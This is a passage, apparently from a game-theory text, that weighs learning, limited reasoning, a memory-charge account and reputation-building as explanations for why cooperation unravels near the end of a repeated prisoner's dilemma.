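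Learning also fits this explanation. A reputation depends on how many steady cooperators there are, and players can only find that out by playing. If they overestimate the number at first, they will stop cooperating earlier as they gain experience. If there turn out to be many, as in the month-long experiment, this unravelling can stop.

Limited reasoning is compatible with either account, since a player may know that some opponents are steady cooperators and still not work out when the others will start to defect. Reputation-building is incompatible with the simplest form of the memory-charge account, in which everybody decides that counting rounds is not worth the charge and plays tit-for-tat to the last round. Players who build a reputation in order to abandon it near the end have to keep count to know when the end is coming.
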